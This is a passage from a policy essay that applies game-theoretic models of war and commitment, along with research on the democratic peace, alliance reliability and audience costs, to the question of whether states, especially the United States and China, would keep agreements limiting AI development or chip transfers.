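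Patience cannot solve this problem. Even a government that valued the distant future as much as the present would cheat in the original example if q exceeded 50%. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) compares rivals in an extreme form of this situation to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation deters neither of them, however long they expect to live side by side, because the one who is shot would be dead and unable to retaliate.

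Whether AI could give a state this kind of lead is in dispute. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt, partly because of nuclear deterrence, that any state could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all others and keep doing so. But they point out that rivals may act on their fear of such an advantage even if nobody could achieve it. A government likewise decides whether to cheat based on its own estimate of q, so a false belief that AI will produce a permanent winner could break an agreement that would otherwise have held.

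### Promises made while power is shifting

The condition for compliance assumes that payoffs stay the same from one period to the next. But payoffs may change, and a state that expects to become stronger has particular trouble making promises that others believe. In his 1995 article, Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight, given that war is costly and some settlement should leave both sides better off. One reason is that governments have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Another is the commitment problem, in which nobody believes a promise because its maker will later gain by breaking it.

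Suppose a rising state and a declining state have to divide something worth 100 a year, and a war would permanently reduce its value to 80. If they fight now, the rising state has a 30% chance of winning everything, so the declining state can expect 70% of 80, or 56 a year. Next year the rising state's chance of winning will be 60%. It could then expect 48 a year from fighting and would accept no less in a settlement, which would leave the declining state with at most 52. A declining state that cares enough about later years will therefore attack now. Both states would prefer a lasting division to war, with, say, 35 for the rising state and 65 for the declining one, but the rising state cannot bind itself to accept 35 when it will soon be able to demand 48.

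In this example, neither government is hiding anything or has misjudged the other. The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, though it does not expect an attack. Greater openness would not remove the problem, and a democracy in the rising state's position would find it just as hard to make a believable promise.

Patience can also make peace harder to keep when power is shifting. The rising state could offer its declining rival the full 100 this year. That offer is just enough if the rival puts a weight of 0.9 on the next year, but at 0.95 it doesn't make up for all the poorer years that follow. So leaders with long horizons, who are better partners when power is steady, may be more dangerous when it is shifting against them.

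The political scientist Robert Powell shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that, as a general rule, bargaining in such cases breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the amount the rising state can secure by force grows by 24 in a year, from 24 to 48, while peace saves only 20. If its chance of winning rose to 50% instead of 60%, the shift would be 16 and a peaceful settlement would be possible.

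Powell shows that the same mechanism operates when striking first brings a large advantage, since a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to attack. It can also operate when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. Fearon's example is Finland's refusal in 1939 to give the Soviet Union a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use the islands to press for more.

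Advanced chips resemble those islands, because a state that receives them in return for a promise becomes better able to break it. Powell's analysis suggests that concessions are safer in small steps, as long as no single step sharply changes the balance of power. That supports delivering chips in stages, as the United States has done in the Gulf. A state that is pulling ahead could also reassure its rivals by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers sometimes did this by letting the others make compensating gains when one of them gained territory.

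Patell and Guest apply these ideas to the United States, which they treat as the state most likely to gain a large lead in AI, and ask how it could convince rivals that it would not use that lead to threaten their survival. Its current behavior may be a poor guide to how it would act with far more power, and a penalty that seems large today might seem trivial beside the gains. Its leaders could also change, or adopt new aims once domination became possible. Patell and Guest therefore see more promise in measures that would make aggression difficult or impossible than in declarations of good intent, though they consider many of these measures speculative. They are more hopeful if rivals are unsure whether the United States will gain a decisive lead, since partial reassurance might then be enough to prevent war.

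The likelihood of such a war is less clear. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to a race for superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of commitment problems. But Erik Gartzke's reply to Fearon, *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary but not sufficient for war. Gartzke compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. On his view, we can use the theory to identify a dangerous situation, but not to predict that a particular agreement will end in conflict.

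### Why a long future can delay a deal

When rivals expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce but may be harder to reach. Fearon's 1998 article explains why. States have to choose a deal before they can enforce it, and they usually disagree about which is best. If they expect the terms to last for decades, even slightly better terms add up to a large gain, so each side has reason to hold out for them.

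He models this as a war of attrition, in which two states prefer different versions of an agreement and each waits for the other to give in. Neither gets the benefits of cooperation while they wait. In his numerical example, both states discount the future by 10% a year, and each values its preferred version about 20% more than the other's. Even in the slowest possible outcome, they have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year, and the average wait is one year. By his formula, halving the discount rate to 5% doubles the average wait to two years.

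The finding depends partly on the assumption that only two versions of the deal are available. Fearon acknowledges that if states can propose any compromise, theory does not clearly predict what they will do. They might agree at once, or still delay to show that they can hold out.

He supports his account with a 1955 memo by John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state. Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Washington thus had a reason to reject arms control even if it trusted Moscow to comply, because it expected better terms later. An American government that expects its lead in computing power to grow could reason the same way about a pacing deal, as could a Chinese government that expects its chip industry to catch up.

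One remedy would be a shorter agreement. In Fearon's model, states settle faster when the benefits of cooperation will last only a limited time, because they have less to gain by holding out. A two-year limit on training runs might therefore be easier to negotiate than a permanent one. But a fixed end date weakens enforcement, because neither side can threaten to withhold future cooperation in the last period. Governments could reduce this problem by leaving open the possibility of renewal.

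Fearon points out that governments have little reason to negotiate seriously over a deal they could not enforce. If monitoring looks impossible, they will discuss how to improve it, sign something vague or not bargain at all. The AI agreements between the United States and China fit this pattern, so their survival is poor evidence that a demanding agreement would last. Studies of only completed treaties have the same problem, because governments may never have attempted the deals where cheating was most likely.

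### Where the simple model could mislead

The condition for compliance treats each state as a single decision-maker, but the people who decide may not bear the losses. Powell shows how this can cause a war that would make no sense for the country as a whole. Suppose a country has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of what is at stake. It should accept any settlement that gives it at least 48% of the total, and its rival should be willing to concede up to 68%. Now suppose whoever holds power keeps 80% of the country's share, and the ruling faction has a 50% chance of staying in power if it settles and a 90% chance if it fights and wins. By Powell's formula, that faction will accept nothing below 71%, so the two countries cannot reach a deal.

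Cheating on an AI agreement could appeal to a leader for similar domestic reasons. The leader might need the support of generals who want better weapons, or of companies that would profit from building larger models. D could then be much higher for the leader than for the country, and breaking the agreement could be rational for the leader even if it left most citizens worse off.

Governments also do not know each other's payoffs, and they can misread the evidence. A data centre that appears to be training a forbidden model may be running an ordinary commercial service. Suppose each period has a 5% chance that a false alarm ends the agreement for good. In the original example, the value of complying then falls from 30 to 23.8, and the longest lag the agreement can survive falls from six periods to four.

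Milder punishment would limit the damage from false alarms. For convenience, Fearon assumed that retaliation would be permanent, but two states could instead race for a while and then return to the agreement. The race would still have to last long enough to deter cheating. In the example, three periods of racing would be enough if detection takes two periods, but 21 would be needed if it takes six. Faster detection allows shorter punishment, which makes the agreement more likely to survive a mistake. Rules built into chips might shorten the lag further. Inspections can also shorten it, but they can expose military secrets.

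The threat of punishment also has to be believable. If both states would do better by restoring the agreement than by racing, a cheating state may expect its rival to forgive it quickly. Punishment may also hurt the state that imposes it, as cutting off chip sales to China would. In the model, if the victim does not respond, the cheating state keeps receiving D, just as it would with a permanent lead. With a lag of two periods, a 38% chance that the victim will do nothing is therefore enough to bring the agreement to the point of failure.

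An agreement still requires spending if each side must stay ready for the other to cheat. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Dwight Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. States that agreed to limit AI might similarly keep data centres and research teams on standby. If this lowered each state's payoff by 0.5 in every period of the agreement, the longest tolerable lag in the example would fall from six periods to five.

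Finally, if a third country keeps developing AI while two rivals hold back, each rival gains less from complying. If this reduced C from 3 to 2.5 and left the other payoffs unchanged, the agreement would survive a lag of four periods instead of six. The problem is smaller while the United States and China together hold most of the world's AI compute.

Additional members could help in other ways. Fearon notes that a state may hold out for less time if the others can go ahead without it. His example is France and Germany, which threatened in the 1980s to form their own free-trade area when talks with Britain stalled. Neither the United States nor China could credibly make that threat in a bargain that depends on both. Several states could also punish a violator more heavily than one could, though each might prefer to leave the punishing to the others.

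### What could a political system change?

Regime type can affect stability only indirectly, by changing quantities in the condition for compliance, and it could change four of them.

- **Leaders' time horizon (d).** A ruler who expects to stay in office for decades may care more about future cooperation than a president near the end of a term. A ruler who fears a coup may care less.
- **Detection lag (k).** A government that controls the press and can silence its engineers may be able to hide a violation for longer.
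- **Gains from cheating (D and q).** These depend on who receives the benefits and whether anyone at home can make the leader pay for breaking a promise. They also depend on how useful a lead in AI would be to those in power.
- **Willingness to punish.** Legislatures, companies and voters may push a government to retaliate or hold it back, while an autocrat may be able to act faster but have his own reasons for letting a violation pass.

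The first three describe the state that might cheat, but the willingness to punish is its partner's. The partner also controls part of the detection lag, through its intelligence services and the speed of its decisions. Whether China keeps an AI agreement with the United States would therefore depend partly on the American political system.

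## What does the democratic peace show, and does it cover agreements?

The democratic peace is the finding that two democracies rarely or never go to war with each other. It describes pairs of states, which researchers call dyads, rather than how peaceful democracies are in general. Democracies fight non-democracies often enough that, on average, they go to war about as much as other states do.

A bargain between the United States and either China or a Gulf monarchy involves a mixed pair, one democracy and one non-democracy. Citing the democratic peace as a reason to distrust such a bargain assumes that states that fight more often also break more promises.

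### From Kant to Doyle

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known early version of the idea in his 1795 essay on perpetual peace. He argued that citizens who must consent to a war will hesitate because they will have to fight and pay for it, whereas a monarch can declare war without giving up his banquets or hunting. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Myth of the Democratic Peace* (2002), Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Thomas Paine had made the basic points before Kant, and Alexander Hamilton had criticised them as familiar folk theory.

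In 1983, the political scientist Michael Doyle compared a list of liberal states with a list of wars since 1816. He found no war between two securely established liberal states, but many between liberal states and others. Kant's point about consent doesn't explain this difference, because taken alone it suggests that republics should avoid war with everyone. Doyle thought both patterns arose because liberal governments presume that a government resting on consent is just and deserves accommodation, and presume the opposite of a government that rules without consent. In a later version of his essay, he wrote that an "extreme lack of public respect or trust" marks relations between liberal and non-liberal societies. If Doyle is right, some of the danger of war between a democracy and a non-democracy comes from the democracy's suspicion.

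### How large is the effect?

Zeev Maoz and Bruce Russett tested the idea statistically in 1993. Their unit of analysis was the dyad-year, meaning one pair of states in one year. They kept only neighbours and pairs that included a major power, since Paraguay and Nepal have little opportunity to fight whatever their political systems. Besides wars, they counted militarised disputes, in which a state threatens, displays or uses force. Russett's book of the same year, *Grasping the Democratic Peace*, gives these totals for 1946 to 1986:

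| Most serious event in the year | Both states democratic | At least one non-democracy |
|---|---|---|
| No dispute | 3,864 | 24,503 |
| Threat of force | 2 | 39 |
| Display of force | 4 | 116 |
| Use of force short of war | 8 | 513 |
| War | 0 | 32 |
| **Total dyad-years** | **3,878** | **25,203** |

Two democracies used force against each other in about 0.2% of dyad-years, compared with about 2% for other pairs. The evidence on war is thinner, because the table would show only about five dyad-years of war between democracies even if they had fought at the same rate as other pairs. Finding none could therefore partly be luck. Disputes short of war are more numerous and show the same pattern, which makes luck a less convincing explanation.

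In *Causes of Peace*, Oneal and Russett (2001) examined democracy, economic interdependence and membership of international organisations using data from 1885 to 1992. In this line of research, they score each pair of states by its less democratic member because they assume that the less constrained state largely determines whether the pair stays at peace. Their book *Triangulating Peace* estimates that raising this lower score by one standard deviation reduces the yearly risk of a dispute by about a third. Raising the score, trade and shared memberships by one standard deviation each reduces it by about 70%. Under this scoring, a change in American democracy would barely affect the predicted risk of conflict with China, because China would remain the less democratic of the two.

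It is safer to say that democracies rarely fight each other than that they never do, because some cases depend on which countries count as democracies. India and Pakistan, for example, both had elected governments when they fought over Kargil in 1999, but whether both counted as democracies is disputed.

### Why might two democracies stay at peace?

Rosato (2003), in *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory*, sorts the proposed explanations into those based on norms and those based on institutions. Each has to explain why democracies fight other states but not each other, so each predicts something about relations between a democracy and a non-democracy.

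| Explanation | Two democracies | A mixed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shared norms | Each expects the other to negotiate and compromise, as its leaders do at home | The democracy distrusts the other government and may fight to free its people. The non-democracy may try to exploit the democracy's preference for negotiation |
| Opposition from the public or interest groups | Both leaders need broad support for a costly war | Only one leader needs it, so the other can threaten force more freely |
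| Slow and visible preparation | Both have time to negotiate without fearing a surprise attack | The democracy may strike first because it fears that the other side could move faster |
| Information | Open debate shows how determined each side is | The non-democracy struggles to show its resolve, so the two may fight although a settlement was available |

Survey experiments give some support to the view that ordinary people treat democracies differently. In a study published in 2013, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked people in Britain and the United States about a country developing nuclear weapons, which was randomly described as a democracy or a non-democracy. Support for attacking its nuclear sites was about 13 percentage points lower in Britain, and 11 lower in the United States, when the country was a democracy. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* reports a replication with about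 3,000 respondents in each of several countries, which found an effect in the same direction in Brazil (−0.21 on the study's scale) and Germany (−0.24). These results suggest that a democratic public would see the same weapons programme as more threatening in a non-democracy, although the experiments measure only what people say about an imaginary attack, and leaders do not always follow public opinion.

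### Do the explanations survive the historical record?

Rosato accepts that democracies rarely fight each other, but argues that none of these explanations accounts for it. He counters the argument from norms by pointing out that liberal democracies took part in 66 of the 108 wars fought between 1815 and 1975 against colonies or peoples outside the system of recognised states. Few of these wars were defensive, and none replaced an autocracy with a more liberal government. Rosato argues that this record matters even though the victims were not democracies, because democracies are supposed to trust each other to use force only for liberal purposes, and the record gives them little reason to do so.

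He also lists American efforts during the Cold War to overthrow or undermine elected governments, including those of Iran in 1953, Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973. Defenders of the theory note that these operations were covert, perhaps because voters would not have accepted an open attack on a democracy. That would help explain why the disputes did not become wars, but it would do little to reassure a partner worried about secret violations.

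Governments may not agree on which countries are democracies. Rosato cites John Owen's study of ten crises between the United States and another country from 1794 to 1898. American politicians agreed on whether the other country was liberal in only one of them, the crisis with Spain that led to war in 1898. Ido Oren found that American opinion leaders stopped regarding Imperial Germany as a democracy as relations with it worsened before the First World War. If relations between countries shape how they perceive each other's political systems, those perceptions cannot fully explain those relations.

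The argument from institutions assumes that democratic leaders have more to fear from a failed war than autocrats do. Rosato compared what happened to both:

| Leaders | Number of cases | Removed from office | Exiled, imprisoned or killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who lost a war | 4 | 75% | 0% |
| Autocrats who lost a war | 89 | 35% | 29% |
| Democrats in a costly war | 15 | 27% | 7% |
| Autocrats in a costly war | 77 | 35% | 27% |

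An autocrat was therefore less likely to lose office after a defeat but much more likely to lose his freedom or his life. In *Probabilistic Causality, Selection Bias, and the Logic of the Democratic Peace* (2005), Branislav Slantchev, Anna Alexandrova and Erik Gartzke reply that the table supports the theory Rosato is attacking. They argue that leaders who expect punishment for losing will avoid wars they might lose. We should then find very few democratic leaders who lost wars, and most of those few should have lost office, which is what the table shows.

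Rosato anticipated this reply. He argues that more cautious leaders should also start fewer wars and get into fewer costly ones, but that democracies go to war about as often as autocracies and suffer high costs almost as often (in 34% of cases, against 42% for autocracies). Four defeated democratic leaders are too few to settle the matter. The figures for autocrats are more useful here, because they show that a ruler voters cannot remove may still be punished severely for a foreign policy disaster.

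Democracies have also acted in secret. Rosato counts about ten surprise attacks since the start of the Second World War. Democracies launched two of them, while about three would be expected by chance. Britain, France and Israel planned the 1956 attack on Egypt so secretly that it surprised even their ally, President Eisenhower. In 1967 Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, said publicly that diplomacy must have a chance, and Israel attacked 38 hours later.

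Slantchev and colleagues object to Rosato's method of arguing from counterexamples. They say that theories of the democratic peace describe tendencies, which other causes can override in a particular case. If open debate helped a democracy show its resolve in only 50 of 500 crises, it would still explain something about those 50. They are right that exceptions cannot refute a claim about probabilities, but a tendency that other causes often override gives only weak guidance about what a particular pair of states, such as the United States and China, will do.

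### Could something else explain the peace?

If democracy does not cause the peace, something else that democracies tend to share might, and Rosato suggests American power. He examined pairs of neighbouring democracies between 1950 and 1990 and found that 90% were in western Europe and the Americas, where the United States was dominant and wanted peace among its allies and neighbours.

Slantchev and colleagues answer that controlling for joint NATO membership does not change the statistical effect of democracy. They add that Austria and Switzerland have been at peace without belonging to the alliance, and that Greece and Turkey have clashed even though both are members. But NATO membership is an imperfect measure of American power, because the United States also dominated Latin America, which the alliance does not cover.

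Gartzke helped to defend the democratic peace against Rosato's method, but in a 2007 article he argued for a different cause, a "capitalist peace" with three parts. Rich countries gain less from conquest, because skills and finance are harder to seize than land. States with similar interests have less to fight about. Open capital markets let a government show how serious it is without using force, because investors withdraw money when it makes threats and it must accept the loss. When Gartzke added measures of these factors to a standard statistical model, the effect of democracy disappeared.

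Allan Dafoe re-examined Gartzke's analysis in 2011 and concluded that the effect of democracy returned once he corrected problems with the model. The disagreement is partly about how to separate causes that occur together, since most rich countries with open markets are also democracies. The two theories differ on pairs of a democracy and a non-democracy. Under Gartzke's theory, the United States could expect peaceful relations with a non-democracy that was rich, shared its interests and was open to foreign capital. The Gulf monarchies fit that description better than China, which still restricts the movement of capital.

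Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, ask how strong an unknown rival explanation would have to be to account for the democratic peace, rather than testing rival explanations one by one. Their reasoning resembles an old argument about smoking. If smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, a hidden gene that causes both smoking and cancer could account for the whole difference only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers. Imai and Lo calculate that a hidden cause of the democratic peace would have to be 47 times as common in pairs of democracies as in other pairs. By this measure, they say, the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

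This is strong evidence that the peace between democracies is not just a by-product of some feature researchers have overlooked. It does not show which proposed explanation is correct. The comparison with smoking can mislead here, because doctors know a great deal about how smoke damages lungs, while political scientists still disagree about how democracy would prevent war. Peace may also help countries become democratic, since a government under constant threat of invasion has more reason to concentrate power, and a test for hidden common causes does not rule this out.

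### Differences among non-democracies

Dividing states into democracies and non-democracies also hides differences that matter for predicting war. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder argued in 1995 that democratizing countries are more likely to go to war than countries with stable political systems. In their account, elections arrive before the courts, parties and independent press that could manage political competition, and threatened elites appeal to nationalism to win votes. They later limited the claim to transitions that stall halfway in countries with weak institutions.

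The evidence for even this narrower claim is fragile. Vipin Narang and Rebecca Nelson showed in 2009 that it depends heavily on a few wars around the break-up of the Ottoman Empire. But if Mansfield and Snyder are right, a partial move toward democracy in a non-democratic partner could make relations more dangerous for a time, even if a full transition would make them safer.

Stable autocracies also differ in whether they have fought regimes of their own type. Mark Peceny, Caroline Beer and Shannon Sanchez-Terry reported in 2002 that no two personal dictatorships, and no two military regimes, had gone to war with each other since 1945. Single-party states had, as when China invaded Vietnam in 1979 while communist parties ruled both. The absence of wars between personal dictatorships may partly reflect that such regimes are often weak and many are far apart.

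Weeks (2012, 2014) studied which individual autocracies start conflicts, rather than looking at pairs of states. She found that civilian regimes in which a party elite can restrain or remove the leader were the least aggressive autocracies, and were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Personal dictators and military rulers started more conflicts. Perry (2021) explains in *Credible Autocracies* that a personal dictator who controls his security services still has to fear the army. Sending it abroad can keep it busy, so a war can help a ruler even while it harms his country. Perry cites research that links international conflict to a fall of about 60% in the risk of a coup.

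Perry's own study compares pairs of states. Two states with strong ruling parties were 44% less likely to enter a militarised dispute than two whose parties differed in strength, and two with strong legislatures were 54% less likely than two whose legislatures differed. He attributes this to parties and legislatures slowing policy changes, so that another government can expect an agreement to survive the leader who signed it. This is one of the few arguments in the literature on war that deals directly with agreements, but Perry measured disputes, not how many agreements lasted. He had planned to trace the growth of trust between China and the Soviet Union through archives, but the pandemic closed them.

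Perry's main example also fits the theory poorly. Russia and China settled a border dispute in 2004 and have remained on good terms since. Yet their earlier friendship, declared in 1950 when communist parties ruled both countries, soured in under six years. The settlement has lasted while Vladimir Putin has concentrated power in his own hands, which should have made Russia a less reliable partner if Perry's argument is right.

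Perry also found that pairs of a democracy and a strong-party autocracy were 61% more likely to enter a dispute than his comparison group of unequal pairs, which is less encouraging for an American bargain with China. Strong-party autocracies seem to get on with each other better than other kinds of autocracy do, but they may have more trouble with democracies. If so, Weeks's finding that party regimes are relatively restrained does not mean that a democracy will find them easy to deal with.

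### From war to agreements

Even if mixed pairs are more likely to fight, war between them is rare. In Russett's data, pairs with at least one non-democracy had no militarised dispute in 97% of dyad-years and were at war in about one in 790. These figures combine mixed pairs with pairs of autocracies, but they show that the starting risk is small. A pair with three times that yearly risk of war would still have about a 93% chance of avoiding war for 20 years. Mixed pairs therefore have many peaceful years in which they could keep or break agreements.

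Peace between democracies does not show that they keep their agreements, since a state can secretly violate a limit for years without fighting anyone. The causes of war and of cheating also differ. Kant argued that citizens oppose war because they lose lives and money in it. Secretly training a forbidden AI model would harm them much less, and they might never hear of it, so public opposition could make a democracy reluctant to fight without making it reluctant to cheat. Secrecy affects agreements more directly, because it lengthens the time before cheating is detected. Rosato's cases of surprise attack show that democracies can hide their plans too, though hiding a plan for a few weeks is easier than hiding a large programme for years.

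A dangerous rivalry can make an agreement easier to enforce. The agreement in the earlier numerical example survives a lag of up to six periods. Suppose an open race between two hostile states also risks war, which lowers the race's value from 1 to −1. Each state then has more to lose if the agreement collapses, so the longest tolerable lag rises to ten periods. But hostility can also raise the value of a secret lead. If the payoff from cheating also rises from 5 to 7, the limit falls back to six. We can't infer which effect is larger just from knowing that two states are prone to war.

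The record of war is also a limited guide to agreements because rivals who fear war have the most reason to sign security agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons because each feared the other, while the United States and Canada need no treaty to stop them attacking each other. If a study found more broken security agreements among mixed pairs, the reason might therefore be that their agreements were more difficult. Determining whether democracies keep comparable promises better requires separate evidence on treaty compliance and on the political consequences leaders face at home for backing down.

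Mixed pairs also vary widely. They include the United States and China, whose armies fought each other in Korea, and the United States and Saudi Arabia, which have been security partners for decades. An average across such pairs is a poor guide to either relationship. A chip supplier to the Gulf can learn more from how much the buyer depends on future deliveries than from how often democracies and monarchies have fought.

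The democratic peace gives one reason to worry about bargains between democracies and non-democracies. A pair with more disputes has more occasions for one government to suspend an agreement in protest at something else, as China did with the military talks on safety at sea after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. A government that already distrusts its partner is also more likely to interpret an ambiguous data centre as a violation. An agreement could then collapse even though both sides had complied with it.

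## Do democracies keep their commitments better than autocracies?

Some studies find that democracies keep their promises to other states somewhat better than autocracies do, and that their commitments are more likely to survive a change of government. Others find no difference, or find that autocracies do better. Most of the evidence comes from military alliances, in which a state promises to help a partner, whereas in an AI bargain rivals would promise to restrain themselves or disclose something.

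### Do allies turn up?

Researchers long believed that when a state went to war, its allies joined only about 25% of the time. The political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds and two colleagues questioned that figure in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000). Many treaties apply only in particular circumstances, such as an attack by a named enemy, so an ally that stays out of some other war has broken no promise. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds compared what states did with what their treaties required and found that they had honoured about 75% of their commitments.

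She then asked how the other 25% differed, using alliances from 1816 to 1944. Governments give things up to form an alliance, so few sign one they already expect to break. Violations should therefore come mainly from states whose situation has changed since they signed, or that have little to lose by breaking their word. The data supported both ideas. States were more likely to violate an alliance if their power or political institutions had changed, if they were major powers, or if they were not democracies. An AI bargain between the United States and China would involve two major powers, one of them a non-democracy, at a time when AI itself might shift the balance of power between them.

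In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argue that democracies may keep their alliance commitments less reliably than other states. Elections remove the people who made a promise, and a new majority may not want to keep it. Honouring an alliance may also burden many voters who see little benefit from it. In their tests, democracies appeared less likely to intervene on behalf of their allies.

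Both results can be right, because an ally can stay out of a war without violating its treaty. Leeds's measure is more relevant to an AI bargain, where each party needs to know whether the other will do what the text requires. But her data end in 1944, when there were few democracies and no nuclear weapons, so her finding is a weak basis for predictions about the United States and China.

### What happens when the government changes?

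A new leader is most likely to abandon an agreement if he depends on different supporters than the leader who signed it did. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) tested this in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, a study of alliances between two states from 1919 to 2001. They recorded each time a leader came to power with the backing of different social groups, and whether the country then left an alliance before its scheduled end. Such changes were associated with early exits in non-democracies but not in democracies.

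In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (2022), Leeds and Mattes found a similar pattern in United Nations votes and economic sanctions. They argue that the way democracies choose leaders and make policy gives a new government less reason and less opportunity to change course. Trade was an exception, since leaders with new supporters were more likely to change trade policy in both democracies and non-democracies.

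That exception matters for AI because chip sales are a form of trade. A Gulf ruler who buys American chips may be relying on the kind of American policy most likely to change after an election. An agreement on military AI would be more like the alliances in the study.

The finding about non-democracies concerns changes in which group holds power, and these are very rare in some autocracies. The Communist Party has ruled China since 1949, and the Al Saud family has ruled Saudi Arabia since the kingdom's foundation. If Xi Jinping handed power to a successor with the same backers, the study would give no particular reason to expect China to leave an agreement. American presidents with different supporters replace each other every few years, so even a small risk of withdrawal at each change could add up. An agreement with a stable autocracy could therefore last longer than one with a democracy,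 although it would be in more danger if the regime fell.

The United States may no longer fit the pattern. Mattes discussed the country's recent changes of president in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (2023), an interview about the book. That was before Donald Trump's second term, when V-Dem recorded a sharp drop in Congress's power to constrain the president. If such constraints keep democratic policy steady, American commitments have probably become less reliable. Counting changes of leader would also miss most of the recent reversals on chip exports, which happened under one president.

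Leadership turnover can help other states enforce agreements. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* models cooperation as a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two states see each other's actions imperfectly. If one leader appears to cheat, the other state refuses to cooperate for as long as that leader remains in office. Citizens can then restore cooperation by replacing him, and will do so if it is easy enough. An elected leader who expects this has a personal reason to comply. Replacing an autocrat is usually harder, so the same threat puts less pressure on him. If China violated an AI agreement under Xi, an American government would also have to either drop the threat or risk going without AI cooperation with China for many years.

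### Why mixed pairs cooperate less

Two democracies or two autocracies may find it easier to cooperate than one of each. Leeds (1999) derived this prediction from game theory in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*. A democratic leader finds it harder to abandon an agreement and suffers more at home if it fails. An autocrat can change course more freely and is more likely to survive a failure. Two democratic leaders can rely on each other's promises, while two autocrats can cooperate without that assurance because a failure would harm each of them less. In a mixed pair, the democratic leader risks serious political harm at home by relying on a partner who can leave easily.

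Leeds tested the prediction with COPDAB, a dataset that classifies reported dealings between governments from 1948 to 1978 by how cooperative or hostile they were. Two democracies or two autocracies cooperated more readily than a mixed pair. However, many mixed pairs had one country in each Cold War bloc, so the rivalry between the blocs may explain part of the result. The data also measure how often governments cooperated, not how often they kept their promises. In Leeds's theory, mixed pairs cooperate less partly because the democracy hesitates to sign at all, which would produce few agreements but not necessarily many broken ones.

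The kind of autocracy matters too. In *Autocracies and International Cooperation* (2014), Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez argued that states cooperate more easily with a government if others at home can hold its leader to account, if the leader cannot change policy at will, and if outsiders can see how it makes decisions. Single-party regimes should meet these conditions better than personal dictatorships or military regimes. Using news reports of dealings between governments from 1990 to 2004, they found that single-party regimes did cooperate more. Perry's study of military disputes found that party-dominated regimes clashed with each other about as rarely as democracies did. Both results suggest that it would be a mistake to treat China and Russia as the same kind of partner.

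### Who punishes a leader for breaking a promise?

Democracies might be more reliable, according to the usual explanation, because voters punish leaders who go back on their word. Political scientists call the political damage a leader suffers at home for publicly backing out of a commitment an audience cost. James Fearon introduced the idea in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), a paper about threats. In his model, two leaders confront each other in public, and backing down becomes more embarrassing the longer the crisis lasts. A leader who would suffer heavily for retreating is less likely to retreat, so the opponent has reason to take his threats seriously. Fearon suggested that democratic leaders would on average face higher audience costs, and could therefore show their intentions more clearly.

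The same logic could make promises more believable. Suppose a leader pays a one-off political penalty, A, when the other state exposes his cheating. The earlier condition for compliance becomes

**dᵏ ≥ (D − C)/(D − R + (1 − d)A)**

In the original example, the agreement survived a detection lag of up to six periods. If the penalty A is 10, twice what the state receives from one period of cheating, the limit rises to eight. If the lag is two periods and voters forgive a leader whose cheating succeeds, the agreement could survive a 51% chance that cheating brings a permanent lead, up from 38%. A large penalty helps, but it cannot make up for very slow detection, because the leader discounts a penalty that comes late and escapes it altogether if nobody finds out.

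#### Can an autocrat face audience costs?

Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that generals, ministers and party officials can punish many autocrats for backing down, much as voters can punish elected leaders. Her argument requires that these officials can act together against the leader, that they disapprove of backing down, and that foreign governments can see that they could punish him. Weeks tested it by comparing how often countries resisted military threats from different kinds of government. Threats from democracies worked no better than those from most autocracies. Threats from personal dictators, who control the careers and sometimes the lives of those around them, were resisted more often.

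Such punishment happened in the Soviet Union in 1964, when Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him. Their complaints included his handling of the Cuban missile crisis. It is less clear whether anyone could do the same to Xi. China abolished presidential term limits in 2018, and he began a third term as party leader in 2022. China still has the institutions of a party state, but Weeks's argument requires that the people in them can act against the leader and that outsiders know they can. This is hard for outsiders to know when the party settles its disputes in private.

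Ordinary citizens may matter as well. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two survey experiments in China for *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), asking people to judge their government's conduct in territorial disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had first explicitly threatened to use force, as the theory predicts. But they approved of vague tough talk even when no action followed, and they disapproved less of restraint if the government justified it by promising success later. A government that controls the media can choose which explanation people hear, so it can probably limit public disapproval when it changes course.

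#### Reasons to doubt audience costs

In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in real crises and found little sign of them. They give four reasons. Leaders usually keep their threats vague enough to back out of. The public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier statement. People may object to a retreat that damages the country's honour whether or not their leader had made a threat. And autocratic opponents may not understand or believe that a public threat makes it harder for a democratic leader to back down.

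This does not contradict the survey experiments. An experiment can hold everything constant except the leader's earlier statement, so it can detect an effect that other factors would obscure in real politics. For an AI bargain, though, the effect matters only if it is large enough to change what leaders do.

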